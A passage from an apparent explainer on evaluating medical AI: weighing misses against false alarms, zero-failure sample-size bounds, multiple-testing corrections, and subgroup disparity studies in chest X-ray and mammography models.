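| Total cost if a miss costs the same as a false alarm | 297 | 308 |
| Total cost if a miss costs nine times as much | 1,265 | 756 |

If misses and false alarms count equally, standard training looks slightly better. The new method avoids 65 misses but adds 76 false alarms, so it looks better once a miss counts as more than about 1.2 false alarms. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* understates the harm of false alarms by treating a second look as only a financial cost, when false alarms also cause anxiety and may put people off later screening. Still, few people would consider a missed melanoma only 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering the standard model's threshold would also have reduced misses and added false alarms, so the counts alone don't show that the new training method is needed.

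Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal among models that predict breast cancer risk. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is above a threshold, and recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. The team trained one model to perform well near 2%. Over all thresholds, it had the worst Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome), at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the three other models. Within the range that matters for tamoxifen, its average cost of errors was 18% lower than theirs. The model did badly at higher thresholds, so its advantage applies only to the tamoxifen decision.

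### Two mammography systems under a strict requirement

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making*, a summary from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, describes two commercial, FDA-cleared algorithms for cancer screening, of which the one with better performance metrics was less safe under the most stringent requirements. The underlying study, *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), proposes the Safety-Aware ROC framework, which replaces the single threshold with two.

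Clinicians first set a minimum PPV for acting on a positive result and a minimum NPV for acting on a negative one. The software then searches the scores of past patients for cut-offs that meet these targets:

- The rule-in safe zone starts at the lowest cut-off for which the patients scoring at or above it meet the PPV target. The system may escalate these cases on its own.
- The rule-out safe zone ends at the highest cut-off for which the patients scoring below it meet the NPV target. The system may set these cases aside on its own.
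- The grey zone is everything in between, and a human expert must review it.

Kim and colleagues applied this to 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 with cancer and 600 without. System 1 had an AUC of 0.928 and System 2 an AUC of 0.882. When both targets were relaxed below 95%, System 1 also left fewer cases for human review. But at 100%, which allows no cancers in the rule-out zone, System 2 cleared 290 patients and System 1 cleared 167, a difference of 123 (95% interval 87 to 150).

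This happens because one badly ranked cancer can greatly shrink the rule-out zone while barely changing AUC. With a target of 100%, the rule-out zone ends at the lowest-scoring cancer. For System 1, that cancer scored above 167 healthy patients and below the other 433, so the zone contains only those 167 patients. AUC is calculated from 400 × 600 = 240,000 pairs of patients, so ranking this one cancer below 433 healthy patients lowers AUC by less than 0.002. Ruling patients out also depends on the low-score end of the ROC curve, which hardly matters for recalls, so a high AUC that comes from the rest of the curve helps little.

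Under the strictest rule, neither system cleared a patient with cancer. System 1 was worse because it could safely clear fewer patients, leaving radiologists to read 123 more of the 1,000 scans than with System 2. It would be less safe only if a hospital used it to clear as many patients as System 2.

The perfect record is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers set the cut-offs on the same patients they used to count the errors. They estimated the interval by repeatedly resampling those patients, which can leave out the lowest-scoring cancer but cannot produce a new one with a lower score. They acknowledge that cut-offs near 100% rest on few cases and may be unstable.

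The effect of an NPV target also depends on prevalence. In this sample 40% of patients had cancer, about 50 times the Dutch rate of 0.8%. If the systems scored patients the same way in ordinary screening, System 2 would clear 48% of healthy women and System 1 would clear 28%. But at 0.8% prevalence, a program that cleared everyone would have an NPV of 99.2%, so it would meet a 99% target while missing every cancer. A hospital would need a much stricter target, or a direct limit on the share of cancers missed.

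A safe zone's predictive value is also an average, so when it is below 100%, it can vary within the zone. A rule-out zone with an NPV of 99% can have near-perfect results at the lowest scores and clearly worse ones near the cut-off.

### Who decides what an error costs

One objection to weighting errors is that the weights are value judgements, on which people disagree. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) measured this disagreement by offering 122 patients and professionals a choice between two CT tests for bowel cancer. One test found an extra cancer in every 5,000 people but sent more healthy people for a colonoscopy. The median participant would accept 2,250 extra false alarms for the extra cancer. The median was 1,250 among professionals and 4,250, the highest number offered, among patients. The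 overall median was only 6 extra false alarms for finding a polyp, a growth that may become cancerous.

These answers are not stable enough to use as exact trade-off values. Of 47 participants who at first accepted even the highest number of false alarms for each extra cancer found, 16 changed their minds after seeing slides about the harms. The researchers told participants that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel in 1 of 500 people. At that rate, 2,250 unnecessary colonoscopies for each extra cancer found would cause four or five perforations.

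Reporting a plain average still involves a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, but nobody has stated or defended it. Accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, which the median participant rejected even for polyps. AUC applies a mix of weightings that depends on the model's scores.

A screening programme's threshold also implies how many false alarms are acceptable to find one more cancer. Van der Waal and colleagues estimate that if a Dutch radiologist flagged 5 more women per 1,000, they would find 0.14 more cancers per 1,000, and if they flagged 5 fewer, they would lose 0.27. The current threshold is therefore best only if finding a cancer is worth between about 18 and 35 false alarms. The researchers conclude that this threshold seems to optimize the trade-off because the gains level off there, but the optimum depends on how many false alarms finding a cancer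 is worth. Boone and colleagues cite a study in which women would accept 500 false-positive mammograms to avoid one missed cancer, which would justify recalling many more women. Two studies from the US, where the screening system is very different, put the best recall rate at 7–9% and 12–14%.

Disagreement about how to weigh false positives against missed cases often matters less than it seems, because an evaluator can test a range of thresholds. Clinicians from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds for ADNEX from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 false positives per malignancy treated, and a 40% threshold means accepting up to 1.5. Across that range, the model had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on no one. If the best model changes within the plausible range, the evaluator can report the threshold at which it changes, and clinicians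 and patients can debate whether their own threshold should be above or below it.

A harder disagreement is whether to trade errors against each other at all. Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed rules such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because meeting the same rule can require very different thresholds, and produce very different numbers of false alarms, depending on the model and the prevalence. An absolute rule can also make a system useless. When Kim and colleagues treated any missed cancer as unacceptable, the best policy for System 1 was to clear nobody. But net benefit has the opposite weakness, since enough avoided false alarms can offset any number of misses, whoever the missed patients are. If one miss counts as much as nine false alarms, a model could miss 30 more of the rare aggressive cancers in the invented test set and offset them by sparing 270 healthy people a recall.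 A separate limit on misses among those cancers would prevent this.

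## How many test cases it takes to show that failures are rare

A separate limit on missed aggressive cancers protects patients only if a developer can show that the system meets it. A system that misses one in ten such cancers would still find all 20 in a test of 20 about 12% of the time, so a perfect result on that test is not strong evidence that misses are rare. The number of cases a convincing test needs depends on the limit, the confidence the claim requires, and how many groups the developer tests.

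### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the error rate must stay below α. A system whose true rate is exactly α handles one case correctly with probability 1 − α. If the cases are independent, so that an error on one does not change the chance of an error on another, it handles n cases without an error with probability (1 − α)^n. A worse system has an even smaller chance. So if a developer chooses n large enough that

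(1 − α)^n ≤ δ

then a system at or over the limit has at most a probability δ of a clean result. After a clean result, the developer can claim with confidence 1 − δ that the error rate is below α. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 test cases with no failures, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

| Limit on the error rate | Error-free cases for 90% confidence | Error-free cases for 95% confidence |
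|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

A limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many cases, while going from 90% to 95% confidence adds only about 30%.

When α is small, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The condition then becomes α ≈ 3/n, so after n cases with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing it. A system that found all 200 of the rare cancers in the invented test set would have an upper bound of 1.5% on its miss rate.

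When a test finds no errors, some common methods of estimating uncertainty are misleading. The Wald interval, the simplest in textbooks, adds and subtracts a margin that depends on the observed error rate, so with no errors the margin is zero. The bootstrap redraws cases from the test set, which contains no errors to redraw. Both methods report an error rate of 0% with no uncertainty. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this fault by using exact binomial probabilities. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared interval methods by simulation on 24 imaging tasks. The number of cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the measure and how the study averaged it.

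A test can also allow some errors if it has more cases. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 473 cases if one error is allowed, or 628 if two are. Allowing errors helps because the zero-failure test often rejects good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 cases. Chen and colleagues suggest planning a study so that an effective device has a reasonable chance of success, such as 80%. For this system, that takes about 1,940 cases and allows up to 12 errors.

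### What counts as a case

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but many test sets contain fewer independent cases than their size suggests. Ten images of one patient share the same anatomy and often the same scanner, so a system that fails on one is more likely to fail on the others. For clusters of m cases with a correlation of ρ between errors within a cluster, a standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten images per patient and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 299 images provide about as much evidence as 157 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures then rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur cautions that the correction is only approximate when used this way.

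The effect can be much larger in video, where neighbouring frames are nearly identical. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* compared intervals that treat every frame as independent with intervals that account for which video each frame came from. The correct intervals were slightly more than twice as wide for software that outlines surgical instruments, tested on 2,231 frames from ten videos. They were 7 to 13 times as wide for software that recognises surgical actions. Because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, doubling the width is equivalent to losing three quarters of the test set.

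Test results can also leave out difficult cases. Many devices first run a quality check that rejects blurred or badly framed images, and some of the rejected images may simply be difficult. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how many cases the check removes and recalculating the results with all of them counted as errors. Suppose a device rejects 15 of 314 images and makes no errors on the other 299. Its error rate on the images it accepts is below 1%, but if the rejected images count as errors, it fails on 4.8% of all the images it receives.

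### Small groups in a random sample

The bound applies to each group separately. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a developer who draws patients at random needs about 15,000 (299 / 0.02) to get 299 from that group on average. About half of such samples would contain fewer than 299. The other 14,700 patients provide no direct evidence about the group.

Only patients who have the disease count as test cases for setting an upper limit on how often an AI misses it. In the Dutch screening study, 256 of 32,980 women had breast cancer. At that rate, a validation test would need about 38,500 women to include 299 cancers. If 5% of cancers were of an aggressive type, the test would need about 770,000 women to include 299 cancers of that type.

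Real datasets are often too small to meet even much weaker requirements. The surgical-video study by Xiang and colleagues had 135 disputed cases for calibration, enough to support a 5% limit at 90% confidence but not a 1% limit. Another dataset they considered had only 20, too few even for a 10% limit. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looked for patient groups in which two clinical prediction models differed in how well they separated sick patients from healthy ones. Only 57 of the 156 groups it assessed had enough patients for an adequate test. The largest apparent difference was in a group where the estimate was quite uncertain, which is common because small groups produce the most extreme results by chance.

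A subgroup analysis that finds no disparity is therefore hard to interpret. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that the disparity may be absent, the analysis may have looked at the wrong features, or the group may have been too small to reveal it. The reported result looks the same in each case. They tested an audit procedure on synthetic patients, so they knew which disparities were real. The number of diseases for which a disparity reached statistical significance had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the disparity's size, and 0.78 with that size divided by the smallest disparity the test could reliably detect. Significance thus depended on the amount of data as well as the size of the disparity.

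### Testing many groups

A search for failing groups usually compares each group with the remaining patients. The null hypothesis is that the two have the same error rate, and a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects a true null 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

The number of possible groups grows quickly when features are combined. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) presents a software toolbox designed to handle this problem. Five recorded features with four values each give 3,124 groups, if a group can be defined by one or more of the features. Testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 156 false alarms on average, even if the system worked equally well for everyone.

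The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests, so with a 5% limit, each of 20 tests must reach the 0.25% level. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses it when comparing subgroups. The correction works however the tests are related, but it assumes that the analyst has counted every comparison, including unreported ones. It also makes real gaps harder to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. André and colleagues applied it to 3,078 tests. Its usual guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related.

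A strict correction may be a poor choice when searching for dangerous failures, because a missed failure leaves patients at risk and gives no one a reason to test again. A false alarm only requires a second test on new cases from the same group, which will usually show whether the failure is real.

To show that every group meets a limit, a developer instead starts from the null hypothesis that each group's error rate is too high. The system passes only if the tests reject all of these nulls. If even one group is over the limit, the system can pass overall only by passing that group's test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Xiang and colleagues use this argument, known as the intersection–union principle, to certify several groups without a correction. Requiring a pass in every group also makes good systems more likely to fail. A system with an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 independent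 groups has only about a 1% chance of passing in all of them.

A developer who plans to claim safety for whichever groups happen to pass needs a correction, because each of the 20 groups is another chance for an unsafe group to pass by luck. With a Bonferroni correction, showing that a group's failure rate is below 1% takes 597 error-free cases instead of 299. Going from one group to 20 only doubles the number of cases needed per group, because that number grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

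### Collecting more cases, or borrowing from other groups

Enriched sampling means deliberately collecting more cases from a small group than a random sample would contain. For the group that makes up 2% of patients, the developer finds 299 members instead of drawing 15,000 patients at random to get about that many. This requires a way to recognise the group in advance, and it assumes that the collected cases resemble those the system will be used on. Cancers from a specialist hospital's archive may be larger or more typical than those at a screening clinic, and an archive cannot include cancers that every doctor missed.

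An enriched test set also distorts the overall average. With 1,000 cases from each of the three groups in the invented example, Model A would make 10 errors on routine scans, 50 on portable scans and 400 on rare cancers, for a raw error rate of 15.3%. Weighting the groups by their shares in the clinic brings the rate back to 2.1%. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* advises developers to report the groups separately and not to treat an enriched set's average as representative unless they adjust for prevalence.

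If no more cases exist, a statistical model can pool information across groups. This technique, called shrinkage, moves each group's estimate toward the overall rate, and moves the estimates for small groups furthest because their data are the least reliable. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* suggests shrinkage as one option for very small groups, for which standard error calculations were unreliable in its simulations.

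Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but it assumes that the groups are broadly alike. Suppose a system has an overall error rate of 2.1% but misses 4 of 10 rare cancers. If the statistical model gives the overall rate the weight of 100 cases, the pooled estimate for rare cancers is (4 + 2.1) / 110, or 5.5%. This correction is sensible if the four misses were bad luck, but if the system does miss 40% of these cancers, it hides the failure that the subgroup test was meant to find. A safety case should therefore also show the unpooled counts.

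### How often studies report intervals

Much published research doesn't let readers judge the statistical uncertainty of even the overall score. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation, the outlining of structures in images, from the 2023 conference of MICCAI, a leading venue for medical imaging research. Only one paper reported confidence intervals, and 54.8% reported no measure of variability. The researchers reconstructed the intervals for 77 papers that gave enough information. The median width was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, three times the median gap between the best method and the runner-up.

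*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same conference's papers on classification, where a system assigns each image to a category, had a median test set of 500 images. The typical claimed improvement in accuracy was 0.01, and confirming a gain that small would take a test set at least eight times as large. A subgroup that makes up 2% of a 500-image test set contains ten images. Even if the system classified all ten correctly, its true error rate in that subgroup could be as high as 26%.

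*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, a later count limited to surgical AI, found confidence intervals in one of 46 papers from the 2023 conference and one of 89 from the 2025 conference. The median number of test videos fell from 22 to 10. André and colleagues note that the FDA requires confidence intervals in submissions for AI devices, but a hospital or developer choosing a method from the research literature will usually have to work out the uncertainty for itself.

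### A clean benchmark against a single failure

The zero-failure bound shows how high the error rate could still be after a test with no failures. Kaur asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind, and whether a single failure should change it more. The analysis is about red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model produce harmful output, but the calculation applies to any series of independent trials.

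It compares two hypotheses. Under one, the harm rate is p. Under the other, it is rp, where r is less than 1. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, so the comparison is between a given rate and half that rate. A clean result in n trials multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

which is less than 1, so the higher rate becomes less likely. Exactly one harmful output multiplies those odds by

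Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^(n−1)

The table applies these formulas to a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench. It gives the results as factors, whereas Kaur gives them in bits.

| Harm rates compared | No harmful output | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 times in favour of the lower rate | 6.8 times in favour of the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.8 times in favour of the lower rate |
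| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.5 times in favour of the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.9 times in favour of the higher rate |

The crossover is where the two results change the odds by equal amounts in opposite directions. For small rates, a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of about e^x, where x = np(1 − r), and a single failure favours the higher rate by about (1/r)e^(−x). These are equal when x is half of ln(1/r), so the crossover rate is

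p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

With 520 trials and r = 0.5, the threshold is 0.133%. Below it, a single failure is stronger evidence than a result with no failures, and above it the reverse is true.

This is a useful correction to the view that clean benchmarks prove nothing, but it is easy to misread. At rates above 0.267%, twice the crossover, a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate. A system with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials on average, so seeing only one suggests that the rate is lower. Only between 0.133% and 0.267% is a clean result stronger evidence for the lower rate than a single failure is for the higher rate. The choice of r also limits how much one failure can shift the odds. When the alternative is half the rate, a single failure can at most double the odds of the higher rate.

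A failure that testers can reproduce is also evidence on a different question, whether the system can fail in this way at all. Kaur calculates that if the testing procedure would produce a false finding with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can fail this way by 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 1%. When failures are rare, a clean result barely changes those odds, however many trials it includes. One repeatable miss therefore disproves a claim that a system never overlooks a tension pneumothorax, but not a claim that it overlooks at most 5% of them. The miss also gives the developer a specific kind of case to collect and test.

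The number of clean trials needed also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. If approving an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a clean result must reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 trials at a harm rate of 1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%. A test that better distinguishes unsafe systems from safe ones can achieve the same reduction with far fewer trials. For example, a single unsuccessful run of a hypothetical search that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones reduces the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of nine.

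### Whether subgroup evidence is out of reach

No affordable study could provide this much evidence for every group when the limit is very low. A limit of one error in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free cases per group, and aviation's targets, around one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, are far beyond any direct test. The same problem arises with very rare conditions. If only 30 cases of a disease are available, a perfect result supports a limit no stricter than about 10%. It is also impossible to gather 299 cases for each of 3,124 combinations of features, or to deliberately sample a group that nobody has identified.

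The objection is much weaker when clinicians can name the groups and the limit on the failure rate is a few percent. Showing that a system misses fewer than 5% of aggressive cancers takes 59 such cancers with no misses, or 200 with at most four. Studies that seem impossibly large have often been sized for random sampling. Testing 299 cases from each of 20 separate groups takes 5,980 cases, well under half of what a random sample would need to include 299 from a single group that makes up 2% of patients.

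It also takes far fewer cases to show that a system is unsafe for a group of patients than to show that it is safe. If a system missed 5% of a certain cancer, it would miss three or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. Three misses in ten are therefore strong evidence that the miss rate is above a 5% limit, but no misses in ten would still be consistent with a miss rate of 26%. Small subgroup tests are therefore worth running, provided that nobody treats a clean result as proof of safety.

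If a maker cannot collect enough cases from a group of patients, it can publish the weaker bound its data support or leave the group out of the device's intended use. Including those patients in a large overall average narrows the interval around that average but adds no evidence about the group.

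## Testing named subgroups and searching for unnamed ones

A developer has to know that a group matters before collecting cases from it. Clinicians can name some groups in advance, such as patients over 80 or people scanned on a portable machine. Others are discovered only when someone studies the system's errors, as happened with the patients without chest drains in CXR-14.

### The steps of a subgroup evaluation

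The choice of groups starts from the intended use. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises developers to define the full range of images the system may encounter, including disease variants, age groups, staining differences and scanner types, before they collect any test data. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls for each variable to have a plausible link to failure and warns against using demographic categories as crude stand-ins for biology.

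*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* describes a model that detects enlarged hearts on X-rays. The heart looks bigger when the beam enters through the patient's chest rather than the back. The model found 59% of enlarged hearts when the beam entered through the back and 46% when it entered through the chest. It found 48% in men and 46% in women, so an audit by sex alone would have shown almost no disparity.

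Someone then has to record these features when each test case is collected, because missing details are hard or impossible to recover later. Homeyer and colleagues also advise checking that features unrelated in the clinic are not correlated in the test set. If one machine scanned most of the older patients' slides, a poor result for older patients could be due to their age or to the machine.

The next step is to fix the operating point. Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, base it on the system's place in the care pathway. For example, software that checks diabetic eye photographs before any human sees them needs high sensitivity above all. The evaluation should apply the clinic's threshold to every group. Chalkidou and colleagues also want developers to limit how many versions of a system they run on one test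 set, because picking the version that scores best overstates its performance.

Evaluators should also set limits before they see the results. Lee and colleagues say that no single number suits every device, and that the limit should depend on how severe the harm could be and on whether misses or false alarms are worse. A limit can apply to each group's error rate or to the gap between groups. The error rate matters more for safety, because a system that misses 30% of cancers in every group has no gap, while one that misses 1% in one group and 3% in another may be acceptable for both.

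Each group's result needs a confidence interval, and so does each difference between groups. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* compares a pneumonia detector's results in men and women, using 250 cases with pneumonia and 250 without for each sex. The model detected 205 of the pneumonia cases in men and 200 in women, a difference of 2 percentage points with a 95% interval from −4.9 to 9.0. It raised 55 false alarms in men and 73 in women, a difference of about 7 points (0.6 to 14.5). The false-alarm interval excludes zero, which is evidence of a higher rate in women. The data do not show that the model misses more pneumonia in women, but they do not rule out a gap of 9 points.

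Some failures are worst in subgroups defined by two features. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* measured how often a chest X-ray model classified sick patients as healthy. The rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points, and gaps between groups defined by combined features were larger than gaps between groups defined by one. Evaluators should choose which combinations to test in advance, because each one has fewer patients and adds another comparison.

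A result outside the limits should lead to a decision. Lee and colleagues list four: go ahead, collect more evidence, restrict the use or add safeguards, and pause or retire the system. They define a disparity as a difference in performance, and a safety signal as a disparity that could plausibly lead to injury given how the clinic uses the system. Documented harm requires evidence of what happened to patients. The imaging studies below measured disparities, but none followed patients to see whether a wrong output changed their care.

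### Sick patients whom a model declares healthy

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public X-ray collections, separately and combined. The combined collection held 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a disease label whom the model labeled "no finding", meaning no sign of disease. They used one threshold for all groups and averaged the results over five training runs.

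In MIMIC-CXR, the collection with the most detailed records, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The hospital had recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 images lacked this information, and the comparisons by race and insurance describe sicker patients than the hospital's overall population.

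The pattern did not hold in CXR-14, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest small numbers as one reason, since the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80. CXR-14 also comes from a research hospital that admits patients because they have an illness it is studying, so they may differ from patients elsewhere.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, looked for similar gaps at a fixed false-positive rate. They built three classifiers on a foundation model that had learned from over 800,000 chest X-rays, and compared them with an ordinary network trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. For each model, they chose the threshold that gave a false-positive rate of 20% across all patients. They then scored each group by Youden's J:

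J = sensitivity − false-positive rate

J is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one no better than chance. The team resampled the 38,240 test images so that differences in age, disease prevalence and the size of racial groups would not distort the comparison.

The foundation model's J for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. For "no finding", it was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women. These differences are relative, so a J 11% below 0.50 would be 0.445. The ordinary network had smaller gaps and performed better overall.

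Glocker and colleagues conclude that the foundation model may be unsafe for clinical use. Their evidence shows a disparity, but J weights missed effusions and false alarms equally, and the study set no maximum acceptable error rate for any group. The foundation model's developers kept its internals private, so the team could only train classifiers on top of it. Retraining the whole model might have narrowed the gaps.

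### Separating overlapping features in mammography

The features of an image can affect a model's performance more than the patient's demographics do. Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, tested a network on 13,390 small patches cut from the mammograms of 5,404 patients. The positive patches were areas that a radiologist had marked for follow-up. The network found 92.7% of them overall, but only 81.0% of those with architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of its normal pattern, often with no visible mass. It found about 94% to 95% of those with masses, asymmetries or calcifications.

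Comparing one feature at a time can be misleading because the features overlap. Breast density falls with age and varies by race, for instance, so a gap between age groups might really be due to density. Woo and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant:

log(odds of a miss) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x records whether a feature is present. The odds ratio for a feature is e^β, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of a miss when the other features stay the same. Architectural distortion had an odds ratio of 2.58 (95% interval 1.82 to 3.64). The odds ratio for Black patients compared with white patients was 0.88 (0.71 to 1.09). Breast density had no statistically significant effect on misses.

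Of these last two results, the one for Black patients is more reassuring, because its interval allows at most a 9% increase in the odds of a miss. The interval for extremely dense breasts, based on 321 patches, runs from 0.62 to 1.94, so the odds of a miss could be almost twice those for fatty breasts. Density did raise the odds of a false alarm, with odds ratios of 2.4 for the second-densest category and 3.9 for the densest.

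The network missed 19% of the positive patches with architectural distortion and, by the study's counts, about 6.5% of the other positive patches, a ratio of nearly three. The study also gives a risk ratio of 1.037 for distortion, which does not fit these raw results and would make the problem look trivial.

Only 118 of the 6,142 positive patches in this study were cancers, so a miss is rarely a missed cancer. The patches also came from a single institution. Even so, the result is a good reason to test any product built on such a network separately on cancers that appear as distortions.

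### Why a gap does not identify its cause

In the 2021 study, the groups with more underdiagnosis also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this to mean that the models were selectively labelling patients in these groups healthy, because random errors would have raised both rates. But the same pattern can appear when a model ranks patients equally well in every group but gives one group lower disease scores. A shared threshold then falls at a different point on that group's ROC curve.

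In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) investigated where such shifts come from. AUC differed little between racial groups in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, but error rates at a shared threshold did differ. In both datasets, Black patients were on average younger than white patients and less likely to have an effusion. The researchers resampled the test images to give the racial groups equal sizes, similar ages and the same disease prevalence.

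| | White, original | White, balanced | Black, original | Black, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients marked "no finding", CheXpert | 20% | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| Sick patients marked "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| Effusions detected, CheXpert | 77% | 78% | 71% | 72% |
| Effusions detected, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 85% | 79% | 80% |

Balancing removed most of the gap in underdiagnosis but none of the gap in detecting effusions. When the team tested each collection with the model trained on the other, the gaps stayed about the same, although the two training sets had very different mixes of patients. Glocker and colleagues infer that the make-up of the test sets may explain the gaps, rather than something the models learned.

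That is plausible for "no finding", where balancing worked, but the swap can't rule out a bias that both collections share. In both, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook disease more often in some groups, the labels will contain those errors in both training and testing.

A gap that disappears after balancing can still matter to patients. Among patients with disease in the original MIMIC-CXR test set, the model wrongly cleared 25% of Black patients and 19% of white patients. A hospital with the same patients could expect the same difference, whatever its cause. A safety claim therefore needs the original figures, while the balanced ones help a developer decide what to fix.

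It is also hard to tell whether a model uses a patient's race. Researchers had tested this by replacing the last layer of a trained disease model and training only the new layer to predict race. If the new layer succeeds, the model's internal features contain information about race. Glocker and colleagues note that the original last layer may still not use that information. In their analogy, sorting objects by colour and sorting them by shape may draw on the same two measurements but combine them differently, so that knowing an object's colour reveals nothing about its shape. They liken the method to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity.

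The right remedy depends on the cause. Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalize underdiagnosis rates, but it will not correct biased labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that thresholds for small groups are unreliable, that the number of thresholds multiplies with every added feature, and that equalizing both kinds of error may require worsening results for one group.

### Auditing errors by hand

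All of these comparisons need a recorded feature, but an error audit can find a group that nobody has recorded. In the audit, an expert compares cases that the system got wrong at its operating point with cases it got right. Any pattern the expert finds is only a hypothesis at this stage, because a person looking through a few dozen errors will often see a chance pattern.

To check whether a suspected feature is linked to errors, evaluators label the whole test set for that feature, preferably without seeing the system's outputs, and compare error rates between cases with and without it. A final test on new cases shows whether the pattern holds beyond the first set.

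### Learning rules from patient records

Reading through errors is slow, and a reviewer would be unlikely to spot some combinations of illnesses in hospital records. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called AFISP that automates the search. The team included researchers from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA.

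AFISP needs a trained model, an evaluation dataset, a performance measure and a list of features that could define a group. In the main example, the model predicted which hospital patients would deteriorate outside intensive care. The team had built it to resemble a system used in 19 hospitals, so the results do not describe that system itself. The dataset covered 60,998 hospital stays, and the 91 features included age, sex, over 80 illnesses and the circumstances of admission. The method has five steps:

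1. Find the worst-performing subset of a given size. Let W be the features and α the share of patients in the subset. Among all sets S of feature values with P(W ∈ S) = α, the software looks for the one with the highest expected loss, E[loss | W ∈ S], where the loss measures how far the predictions were from the outcomes. Because S depends only on the features, the software cannot just pick out the individual errors.
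2. Repeat this for different values of α and plot the results. In the example, AUC fell from 0.986 for all patients to 0.919 for the worst 5%. A nearly flat curve would mean that the method had detected no weak group definable by these features.
3. Set a minimum acceptable performance and take the largest subset that falls below it. The team used the AUC of a simpler model, 0.944, which gave a subset of about 10% of patients.
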